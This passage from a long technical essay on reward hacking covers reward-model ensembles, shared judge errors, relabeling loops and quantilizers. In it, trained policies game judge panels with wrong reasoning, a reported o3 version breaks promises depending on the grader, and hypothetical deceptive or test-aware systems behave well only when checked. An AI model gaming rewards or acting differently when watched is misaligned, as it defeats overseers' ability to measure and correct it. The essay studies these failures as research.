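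Using a more cautious rule instead of the mean made little difference. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores often fell as training continued with a single reward model, but rarely did with an ensemble from different pretraining runs. But the larger model had learned from the same judgments as the ensemble and could share its errors. When the researchers asked a separate language model to compare the outputs, they found more deterioration.

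Every task had exploits that the ensemble did not prevent. About 8% of the assistant replies in the human data contained lists, with no difference between preferred and rejected replies. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's replies contained them. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the post. Summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. In each case the ensemble members rewarded the same behavior, so averaging their scores did not help.

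Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between answers labeled good and answers labeled bad, but underestimate it far from the data. Optimization moves the outputs there, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. For example, people slightly preferred longer summaries, and every member extended this preference to summaries far longer than any in the data.

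The same thing happens in the running example. If a designer fits one line to each of five separate sets of 1,000 audits, every line has a slope close to 0.8. At a score of 6, their predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.12, while the actual error is 104.8.

### Does disagreement track error?

Gleave and Irving had already found signs of the problem in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model on human comparisons of summaries. When they used disagreement to decide which comparisons to add to the training data, the ensembles learned no faster than with comparisons chosen at random.

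To compare each case's disagreement with its actual error, Gleave and Irving treated a reward model trained on the full dataset as the truth, then trained ensembles on part of the data with labels from that model. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good overall calibration does not show that disagreement can identify which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining caused the weak correlation, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results are consistent with that explanation.

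A weak correlation between variance and error is partly unavoidable. *POETS* (2026) considers an ensemble with normally distributed errors whose variance is exactly right in every case. The ordinary correlation between variance and squared error is still at most 0.577, because even a very uncertain prediction is sometimes almost right by luck. Gleave and Irving's 0.36 is a rank correlation and uses a different measure of error, so this limit does not apply to it directly, but it still should not be judged against a standard of 1.

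### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors averaging removes and which ones disagreement can reveal. Suppose J models, which they call judges, score an action. Judge j's score is

U_j = V + C + I_j,

where C is the common-mode error, which all the judges share, and I_j is judge j's individual error. The mean score is V + C plus the average of the individual errors. Averaging shrinks the individual part and leaves C as it was. Disagreement depends on each score minus the mean score, and in that subtraction both V and C cancel. So a shared error survives averaging and causes no disagreement.

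If C and the individual errors are independent and average zero, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(C) + Var(I)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(I),

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Suppose there are five judges, each with an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then Var(C) = ρ and Var(I) = 1 − ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent judges | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
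|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The second column is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) for J judges with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges count as about 1.7 independent ones, ten count as 1.8, and adding more never brings the count above 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the optimized model gets closer to the best attainable true reward as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, but that shared mistakes limit how close it can get.

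The variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement add up to 1 here, so for judges of a given accuracy, less disagreement means a less accurate mean. A designer who reads disagreement as uncertainty will put the most trust in the panel with a correlation of 0.9, whose mean is the least accurate of the three.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

No statistic computed from the scores can recover C. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. They take any quantity h that varies between actions and averages zero over the candidates, add it to each action's true value, and subtract it from every judge's error on that action. Each score is the true value plus the error, so the scores don't change, and neither does anything a designer could compute from them.

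Suppose five judges all give an exploit a score of 6. Its true value may be −100, in which case every judge is wrong by 106. Or h may add 106 to the true value of exploits and subtract about 0.01 from that of ordinary actions, which keeps the average of h at zero. The exploit is then worth 6, and all five judges are right. To tell which case holds, the designer needs a measurement from outside the panel or a justified assumption about how the judges err.

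Penalizing disagreement can make the choice worse. Suppose the judges unanimously score an exploit at 3, while the best ordinary action has a mean score of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6 between judges. An agent that maximizes the mean score picks the ordinary action. If it first subtracts one standard deviation, the ordinary action's score falls to 2.6 while the exploit's stays at 3, so the agent picks the exploit.

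An ensemble is still useful if most exploits fool only one judge. Suppose the ensemble screens out 90% of the exploits in the running example and nothing else changes. Best of 10,000 then selects an exploit in 9.5% of choices instead of 63%, and the average true value rises from −62 to about −7. The probability of selecting an exploit returns to 63% with 100,000 candidates, so the screening lets the agent search ten times as many candidates at the same risk.

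### How much search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab also limit how far the winner's score can exceed its true value, given an assumption about tails. For a given prompt, each candidate's mean error must average zero and be sub-Gaussian, which here means that large errors are no more likely than a normal distribution with variance v would allow. The candidates do not have to be independent of each other. In best of n, the winner's expected error is then at most

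√(2v log n),

where log is the natural logarithm. A constant error shared by every candidate for the prompt would add to this.

The winner's error is at most the largest error among the n candidates, so it is enough to bound the largest error. For any t > 0, e^(t · largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t · error) over all n candidates. Under the tail assumption, the average of that sum is at most n·e^(t²v/2). The largest error therefore averages at most (log n)/t + tv/2, and choosing t to minimize this expression gives the bound.

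Since the winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, the expected loss of true value is at most twice the bound, or 2√(2v log n).

With 100 candidates, the bound on the winner's error is 3.03 for one judge with v = 1, 2.35 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.36 for five independent judges. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises each bound by only 41%, so hard search does limited damage if the assumption holds.

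The running example violates the tail assumption. Suppose its proxy is the mean of a panel whose members all share the exploits. The variance of the error, with exploits included, is about 1.5. Using this variance as v gives a bound of 5.3 for best of 10,000, but the winner's error averages about 67. The tail assumption requires a v of at least 610, which raises the bound to 106, the full error of an exploit.

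During training, the assumption must also hold for each new candidate even after the search has learned from all the earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab do not claim that it does for a policy that keeps adapting to its judges.

### Measuring the shared error with two anchors

An outside estimate of the true value, which Afrin and Shihab call a quality anchor, can reveal the shared error. But the anchor has its own error, and subtracting the anchor from every judge's score puts the same error into every result, where it looks exactly like an error the judges share.

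With two anchors, the designer can estimate the variance of the panel's mean error, Ē, if the anchors' errors, A₁ and A₂, average zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The designer can measure Ē − A₁ and Ē − A₂. When these two differences are multiplied, every term containing an anchor's error averages zero, so the average product is the variance of Ē. In a simulation with four judges and anchor errors with a variance of 1, the true variance of Ē was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one anchor and 0.623 with two.

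Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one measured quality poorly there. An anchor that shares the judges' error is worse than a noisy one, because subtracting it removes the error the designer is looking for. An anchor that works by a different mechanism, such as a program that checks the final answer, is more credible.

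The method also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee that uses the two-anchor variance estimate instead of the assumption about tails, for scores within a fixed range. They tried it on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee ruled out nothing. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need roughly 100,000 pairs.

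### How independent real judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 2.18 independent ones. By the same calculation, adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

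The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But in Kohli's main analysis, question difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall.

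Afrin and Shihab found a similar result for reward models. A panel of four from three families was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. In another test, they formed every possible panel from five reward models and used each to choose among up to 32 answers to mathematics problems. The panel of five overstated the quality of the chosen answer clearly less than single models did, and it chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often.

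They also compared the mean with five other rules, including the minimum, a penalty for disagreement, and weights based on the judges' correlations. None was reliably better at picking correct answers. The mean picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. The test gives no sign of a large difference between rules, but it could easily miss a modest one because the small language model that wrote the answers was rarely right.

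### Training against a panel

Picking the best of 32 is weak pressure compared with training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics, with four models from different families as judges. The reward was the judges' average log-probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The model had learned to support wrong answers with formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judges the true answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

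*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Zhou, in which training raised the share of answers the judge accepted but not the share that were correct. Judges from other model families also missed the errors. Shared errors can also make scores too low. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a doubt shared by the judges became a refusal in the trained model, and using a jury did not prevent this.

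These results are evidence against relying on judges from different companies to catch each other's mistakes. The experiments whose details are known used small models and mathematics, and a more varied panel may last longer before it fails. But the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment is what a common-mode error would produce, and a designer watching only the panel's scores would have seen steady improvement.

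### Measuring distance from the data

*RewardUQ* (2026) estimates uncertainty with two kinds of ensemble, a Bayesian scoring layer, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to produce several predictions. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also finds that existing methods help on some preference datasets more than on others. *RewardUQ* uses only fixed sets of comparisons, so it does not show whether the estimates stay reliable under optimization.

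Another approach measures how unusual an answer is instead of how much the judges disagree about it. This could catch an exploit that every judge overrates, as long as the exploit looks unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The prediction error is small for familiar kinds of answer and tends to be large for strange ones, so they subtract a multiple of it from the score. Training the network requires typical answers but no measurements of true value.

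They trained it on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at best of 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three, including the two it had not been trained for. But on the harder sets the agent did best by ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. Even on GSM8K, typicality alone gave nearly the whole gain. One reason is that typical answers follow the required format. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong and badly formatted answer fell from first to 996th out of 1,000. The method would also mark down an exceptionally good answer for being atypical.

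The design determines which answers count as unusual. When Yu and colleagues had the network predict random features instead of the reward model's own, best-of-512 accuracy on GSM8K was at most 74.9%. Larger networks that predicted the features more accurately also did slightly worse, apparently because they predicted the features of unusual answers well too.

Distance from the training data and disagreement between models can give opposite indications of risk. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models trained on fixed preference data, with a setting that controls how closely each model must stay to its starting point. Under stricter settings, the models' answers were closer to the reward model's training data, but the reward models disagreed more about them. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of answers that the stricter models gave. It concludes that such conservative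 training increases reward hacking when the model later continues to learn, so distance was the misleading measure in this case.

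## Learning the error from cases the optimizer selects

A designer can find out where a proxy is wrong by measuring the true value of the actions the optimizer favours during its search, adding the results to the data and refitting the error model. Disagreement between models, or distance from the data, can only suggest where the proxy may be wrong. Measuring also doesn't require a prior over exploits, an assumed correlation or a panel of judges.

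### How the loop works

Each round has four steps:

1. The agent searches with the current error model, exactly as it would in real use.
2. The designer measures the true value of the winner, and perhaps of a few runners-up.
3. The designer adds these measurements to the earlier ones and refits the error model.
4. The agent searches again with the refitted model.

In the running example, about 76% of actions that score above 4 are exploits. Measuring two of these actions finds at least one exploit 94% of the time, whereas 1,000 random audits usually find none. The agent has to score about 7,600 candidates to find one action above 4, but scoring takes little effort.

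A measurement is informative if the error models that still fit the data predict different results for it. Suppose the designer is unsure whether exploits exist at a rate of one in 10,000 or not at all. A random audit barely helps distinguish these models, because both predict an ordinary action almost every time. For an action scoring above 4, the model with exploits predicts an ordinary result with a probability of 24%, while the model without them predicts it with certainty. An ordinary result there favours the model without exploits by about four to one, and it would take about 14,000 random audits without an exploit to shift the odds as much.

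The designer can also rehearse the whole search, for example by running best of 10,000 a hundred times and measuring each winner. An exploit that scores 6 wins practically every time it is among the candidates, so 100 clean measurements effectively rule out such exploits among a million candidates. The earlier formula for missed exploits then applies with a million in place of the number of audits. Whatever the exploit rate, there is at most a 0.37% chance that all the rehearsals find no exploit and the next real search picks one. The rehearsals must use the same search and the same error model as the real agent. If the designer refits the model after the last rehearsal, the search will select different winners, which nobody has measured.

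### When the refitted model has the wrong shape

Correct measurements do not help if the error model can't fit them. Suppose the designer adds one exploit, with a score of 6 and a true value of −100, to 1,000 ordinary audits and refits a straight line to predict true value from score. The slope falls from 0.80 to 0.19. The line still rises, so the exploit still ranks first, with a predicted value of about 1.1. After the designer adds a second exploit, the slope is −0.37 and the agent prefers the lowest scores. With 10,000 candidates, it picks an action with a predicted value of 1.2 and a true value of about −3.1.

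The next round would reveal this mistake too, but no number of rounds will make a straight line fit the error, whereas a model with a break in it can fit right away. If the agent rejects everything above 4, its choices from 10,000 candidates are worth 3.0 on average, instead of −62.

### Reweighting the old labels

No line fits all the actions, so the best-fitting line depends on which ones the designer measured. Reward models have the same limitation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers the case where no reward model of the chosen form matches people's preferences exactly. The model that best fits the starting policy's answers is then generally not the one that best fits the trained policy's answers, even with unlimited data.

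Their method refits the reward model without collecting new labels. It weights each old comparison between two answers by the probability that the current policy would give both answers, divided by the probability that the starting policy would. The researchers alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward model with updated weights. They also change the KL penalty so that it keeps the policy close to where it was at the latest refit, instead of close to the starting policy.

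The paper includes an error bound. Let L be the refitted model's expected loss when it predicts preferences between the current policy's answers, and let L* be the lowest loss that any reward model of the same form could reach. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L − L* ≤ 4WR + WC√((2/N) log(2/δ)),

where N is the number of comparisons, W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss on one comparison. R measures how well models of this form can fit pure noise in N comparisons, and it shrinks as N grows. Enough data therefore removes the error, but W multiplies both terms. If two answers have each become ten times as likely, their comparison has a weight of 100, and the second term needs 10,000 times as many comparisons to stay the same.

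In the experiments, a larger reward model stood in for the human judges. On summaries of Reddit posts, a billion-parameter model beat the reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after training with the new method, averaged over three runs. The new method improved on standard training in all six combinations of task and model, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

It is doubtful that the weights contributed much to this gain. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues capped the probability ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001, so no comparison can get a weight above 1.0023, and one that has become a million times less likely still gets 0.986. This makes W harmless, but it also makes the refitted model close to an unweighted one. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% for standard training, 67.5% when only the KL penalty changed and 71.7%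 for the full method. The change to the penalty thus accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The rest is about four points, and changing the exponent moved the result by as much, with no clear pattern.

Reweighting does nothing for the designer in the running example. The 1,000 measured actions include no exploit, whatever weights they get.

### Repeated rounds with new labels

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that learning from a fixed set of comparisons is limited by which answers the set covers, so developers need to collect more comparisons during training. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new comparisons over four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters compared the answers,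 and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model and then a new policy.

Under strong optimization, the gold score of the first round's policy fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies trained equally far from the starting point kept positive scores if the researchers had restarted each round's training from the original policy. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because this gave it four times as much data. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first one, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same.

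Restarting the policy each round mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers having become too uniform for further training to change. Improving the reward model may not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

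The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four under every design tested. Within each round, the difference between the proxy and gold score distributions shrank, then grew again as the policy moved beyond the answers the gold model had compared.

Shorter rounds give the policy less time to move away from the labeled data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. The policy generates sixteen answers to each prompt, and a simulated human chooses between two of them. The paper reports that the performance of earlier methods of this kind eventually collapsed, so frequent labels do not guarantee stability.

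The choice of which answers to label also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a baseline that samples up to 200 attempts from the current policy in each round and requests labels for the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most. This can miss an exploit that every ensemble member overrates, whereas measuring the highest-scoring attempts would find it. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) refits the reward model on the policy's latest answers without new human labels. This saves work but adds no outside measurement that could expose an error the reward model keeps making.

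### Designing proteins with a model

Protein engineers use a similar loop, but they can run few tests. The benchmark campaigns in *ALF* (2026), a framework for choosing experiments, start with 5,000 measured candidates and add only 25 in each of ten rounds. Engineers would therefore like to know how far to trust the predictions before running the tests.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, built prediction intervals for this case of feedback covariate shift. To decide whether a value y belongs in a new protein's interval, the method adds the protein to the data with y as its measured value. It then leaves out each earlier protein in turn, refits the model on the rest and computes the probability that the design procedure would propose the omitted protein. It weights each prediction error by this probability divided by the protein's original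 sampling probability. The value y stays in the interval unless its error is unusually large among the weighted errors.

A test of this method used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness other researchers had measured. The model learned from 96 to 384 of them, and selection then favoured new variants with high predicted brightness. The 90% intervals contained the measured brightness about 90% of the time, even under strong selection. With little data, however, many intervals covered the whole range of possible values.

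The intervals also showed when a harder search stopped being useful. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with selection pressure, but beyond a moderate pressure, the engineer became less likely to get a design whose whole interval lay above the brightness of a natural parent protein. In a second test, on the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17% of designs had infinitely wide intervals at the highest pressure. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using such results to choose the pressure, but Prinster and colleagues later showed that this kind of choice can invalidate the guarantee.

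*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* later extended the intervals to several rounds. In its experiments, the one-round method fell below its target coverage in rounds two to four of five, while the new method stayed above it. An exact calculation must consider every order in which the data could have arrived, which soon becomes infeasible, so the new method tracks only the last few rounds. With a neural network as the model, tracking three or four rounds was enough to keep the target coverage through ten rounds, although some intervals were again infinitely wide.

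These guarantees hold because a protein's brightness does not depend on who chose to test it or why.

### What a label costs

Suppose the designer in the running example can learn an action's true value either by inspecting it, which costs 0.1 per action, or by executing it, which costs 100 if the action is an exploit. The table gives the average cost of measuring actions until the first exploit is found.

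| Actions measured | Measurements needed | Cost by inspection | Cost by execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the base distribution | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Actions scoring above 4 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 99 |

Measuring the highest scorers reduces the effort of inspection by a factor of thousands, but it hardly reduces the harm from execution, because the designer still has to suffer one exploit to learn about it.

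Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what the agent would otherwise do. If it would keep choosing the best of 10,000 actions by uncorrected score, learning to avoid actions that score above 4 gains 65 per choice, so two choices are enough to make up for an exploit that loses 100. With the best of 100, the gain is only about 1 per choice, so making up for the exploit takes about 100 choices. But a designer who already refuses actions above 4 has little reason to execute one. Even if all of them turned out to be ordinary, allowing them would add only about 0.12 per choice, and it would take more than 800 choices to make up for one exploit.

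This arithmetic holds only if there are later choices. If a trial can kill a patient or destroy the system being improved, nothing learned from it can make up for the loss. Prinster and colleagues limit how often such trials happen by capping how much more likely the new policy can make any action. In one of their experiments, a language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modelled on protein design. More than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules when there was no cap. The search did slightly better with a moderate cap because it wasted fewer tests.

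A broken rule there only wasted a test, so the designer could tolerate many. The tolerance for serious harm must be much lower. Suppose the designer in the running example allows a 1% risk of an exploit per trial and has run 1,000 audits without finding one. The method treats the next action as harmful and gives it a weight equal to the cap, so the cap can be at most about 1% of the total weight, which is about 10. The trial policy can then meet an exploit at most ten times as often as a random draw would, or once in 1,000 trials. The designer can raise the cap as more clean trials come in, but learning is slow when each trial has to be safe. The method also controls only the average risk, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trial is harmless.

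### How the loop can fail

The label may itself be a proxy. Studies of biological sequence design often replace the laboratory test with a learned model, and *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) finds that such models are inconsistent enough with each other to undermine comparisons between design methods. The experiments of Wolf and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the same model to supply the labels and to measure success. They therefore show what the loop can do when the labels are right by definition.

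Wrong labels can leave the designer worse off than no labels. If an exploit fools the inspector into recording 6 as the true value, the refitted model predicts 6 instead of 4.8. The prediction is now too high by 106, and the designer has a measurement that seems to confirm it.

Delayed feedback does similar damage. Suppose the agent chooses the best of 10,000 options once a week, and an exploit looks excellent for a year before its harm appears. By then the agent will have taken about 33 exploits, for a total loss of 3,300, and every refit during that year will have made the designer more confident in them.

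A successful repair can also move the search to a rarer exploit. Suppose there are two further kinds, with the same score and true value, at rates of one in 100,000 and one in a million. With all three kinds present, the average true value from 10,000 candidates is about −66. If the designer learns to recognize each kind by a distinguishing feature, the average rises to about −8 after the first repair and to about 2 after the second. But each kind is harder to find than the last, and the designer must score about 3 million candidates for a 95% chance of finding an example of the third. If the agent searches ten times as many candidates after each repair, it still picks an exploit at least 63% of the time.

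*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates the repairs. During training, a separate language model reads the answers that training is reinforcing and describes any new reward hacking it notices. A judge then penalizes answers that match the descriptions. This can keep up with exploits the language model recognizes, but it leaves the others in place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that a policy and an evaluator that keep adapting to each other will settle on a better-hidden form of reward hacking.

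The loop gives the least protection when the system reacts to being labelled. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, how often a late version of o3 broke its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. If a deceptive system behaves well whenever it expects a check, it produces the same labels as an honest one. By the earlier test, the designer then cannot learn from any number of those labels which system they have. They would have to measure actions the system takes when it does not expect a check, and the system may already have carried out those actions by the time they are measured.

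### Where the conditions hold

| Setting | The label is close to the true value | Bad trials do little harm | Harm shows quickly | The system ignores the labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a protein in a laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed of a program, tested on an isolated machine | Yes, if the tests also check its output | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Page design on a shopping site | Partly | Yes | Not always | Yes |
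| Language model answers rated by people | Partly | Usually | Not always | Not reliably |
| Hiring by interview score | Only after years | No | No | No |
| Drug for long-term use | Partly | No | No | Yes |

The protein example meets every condition, so its guarantees are useful in practice. The program example usually meets them too, but a capable coding agent may recognize the isolated machine and write a program that behaves differently there. A two-week trial of a page design can measure sales well but miss customers who leave later. Hiring meets almost none of the conditions, because the employer learns slowly, mistakes are expensive, and applicants prepare for whatever interviewers reward.

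A designer can sometimes meet one condition by weakening another. Testing a drug in cell cultures, or a traffic policy in a simulator, makes bad trials harmless and gives results sooner. But the labels then describe the cell culture or simulator rather than patients or real traffic, so the designer also needs an error model for that difference.

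## Limiting choices by a trusted base distribution

A designer who can't model an exploit, guess the size of its error or risk trying it can still limit how far the agent departs from actions with a good record. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Within that fraction, an action people take twice as often is twice as likely to be picked. With q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that can use only actions the base distribution produces. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* summarizes.

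Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer divides the probabilities in the top fraction by q and sets the others to zero, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q.

Let c(a) be the action's cost, the harm that the designer has not modelled, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

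average cost under the quantilizer ≤ average cost under the base distribution / q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

The bound uses a single average, so the designer does not need to know the error of any particular action. Suppose a delivery firm can tell from its accounts that its dispatchers cause unexplained losses of $2 per decision on average, but does not know which decisions cause them. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of what dispatchers would do then causes at most $20 of these losses per decision on average, even if they all come from the decisions that the proxy ranks highest. The correlation-based worst cases also use averages over the base distribution, but they need a standard deviation too.

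The designer doesn't need to know the probabilities P(a) either. The agent can draw N actions from the base distribution and pick at random among the qN with the highest scores. Action a appears N × P(a) times on average, and each draw has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked, so the cap holds exactly. Best of 100 has N = 100 and q = 0.01. Drawing 1,000 actions and picking at random from the top ten has the same cap, but in the running example it raises the average score for ordinary actions from 2.51 to 2.65.

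### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among rules that give this protection. If a rule gives some action more than 1/q times its base probability, it breaks the bound when that action is harmful and all others are harmless. So a rule that satisfies the bound for every possible assignment of harm must cap each action at 1/q times its base probability. To get the highest average score under this cap, a rule gives the best-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one. By then it has covered the top fraction q of the base distribution.

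The protection does not cover actions outside the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a strategy's performance has no lower bound if it might choose an action that has zero probability under the base distribution. Such an action can be arbitrarily harmful without changing the average under that distribution.

Some agents add a bonus for resembling human demonstrations to the proxy score, then choose the single best action. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any exact action has a base probability of zero, so these agents have no guarantee. A quantilizer keeps its guarantee because it picks at random from a range of actions.

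### The exploit under a quantilizer

The exploits in the running example have the highest scores, so a quantilizer makes them exactly 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does.

| q | Share of choices that are exploits | Average true value if there were no exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.33% | 1.81 | 1.48 |
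| 0.01 | 1% | 2.13 | 1.11 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 2.69 | −7.6 |

With the best q, about 0.03, the agent gets a little under half of the 3.1 that best of 10,000 would get without exploits, but it avoids the −62 that best of 10,000 gets with them. The designer did not have to imagine the exploit, find a feature that identifies it or assign it a prior probability.

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker here. A 0.03-quantilizer has a KL divergence from the base distribution of log(1/0.03), or about 3.5. Of all policies with at most that divergence, the one with the highest average score chooses an exploit 35% of the time and has an average true value of about −35. The quantilizer's cap applies to each action separately, but KL divergence grows so slowly with the probability ratio that a policy can make a rare action far more likely and still stay within the limit.

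### Estimating the average cost

The designer still has to know the average harm under the base distribution, and the rate of rare exploits is hard to estimate. If 1,000 audits find no exploit, the exploit rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A 0.03-quantilizer could then choose an exploit 10% of the time. To certify that it does so at most 1% of the time, the designer needs about 10,000 audits that find no exploit. In the running example, the chance of that is only 37%.

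Counting exploits is also not enough without a limit on how bad a single exploit can be. If exploits were worth −10,000 each, the average true value at q = 0.03 would be −31.5. The limit has to come from something other than audits, such as a spending cap that the agent can't lift.

Suppose the designer does know that no exploit is worse than −100. The next table shows the best average true value a quantilizer can then guarantee, at 95% confidence and assuming the model of ordinary actions is right.

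| Clean audits | Best q | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 1.5 |

With 1,000 audits, the guarantee is hardly better than doing nothing. But the designer can compare any number of values of q, because one limit on the exploit rate covers them all. This avoids the problem that Prinster and colleagues found with choosing a policy by its estimated risk.

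Quantilizers are most attractive when the base distribution has a long history and people would have noticed serious harm. If human staff have made ten million decisions without a disaster, each decision counts as a clean audit for disasters, although nobody inspected it. The disaster rate is then at most about three in ten million, and even a 0.001-quantilizer would cause a disaster in at most three of every 10,000 choices. This reasoning fails if the harm takes longer to appear than the record covers, or if the agent works in different circumstances from the staff.

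### When the proxy can also be too low

The bound assumes that costs are never negative, so an action is never better than the designer's estimate. Carey examines what happens without this assumption. The true value is the proxy score plus a hidden part, which averages at least −k over the base distribution. If the hidden part is never above c, its average under a quantilizer is at least

−(k + (1 − q)c) / q.

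In the running example, with the corrected score as the proxy, k is about 0.01. The hidden loss at q = 0.03 is then at most 0.35 if c is zero, but the limit rises to about 33 if c is 1, because hidden gains on most actions could offset much larger losses on a few without changing the base average.

Carey also proves which strategy has the best guarantee under other assumptions.

| Limits on the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
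|---|---|---|
| Never above zero | Quantilizer | Its average score, minus k/q |
| Never below −c, but no upper limit | Maximizing or copying the base distribution, whichever guarantees more | Highest score minus c, or average base score minus k |
| No limit in either direction | Copying the base distribution | Average base score minus k |

The middle row applies if the designer knows how far the proxy can overrate an action. With a highest score of 6 and an error of at most 2, maximizing guarantees a true value of at least 4. If the error can be 106, as it is for the exploits, maximizing guarantees only −100, and copying the base distribution is better. No quantilizer between maximizing and copying has a better guarantee than both.

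If nothing limits the hidden losses and gains, any departure from the base distribution is risky in the worst case. An agent that departs from it takes some actions more often than the base distribution does and others less often. The actions it takes more often could have a huge hidden loss, and those it takes less often a huge hidden gain, in amounts that cancel in the average over the base distribution.

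A designer should therefore ask whether actions in the base distribution have valuable effects that the proxy ignores. For example, human programmers often fix unrelated bugs they come across. If the proxy rewards only finishing the assigned task quickly, a quantilizer may select the attempts that leave those bugs unfixed. MIRI lists a related weakness: ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when actions from the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected value. When people act, the large gains and losses may cancel out, but a quantilizer can multiply the losses without keeping the gains.

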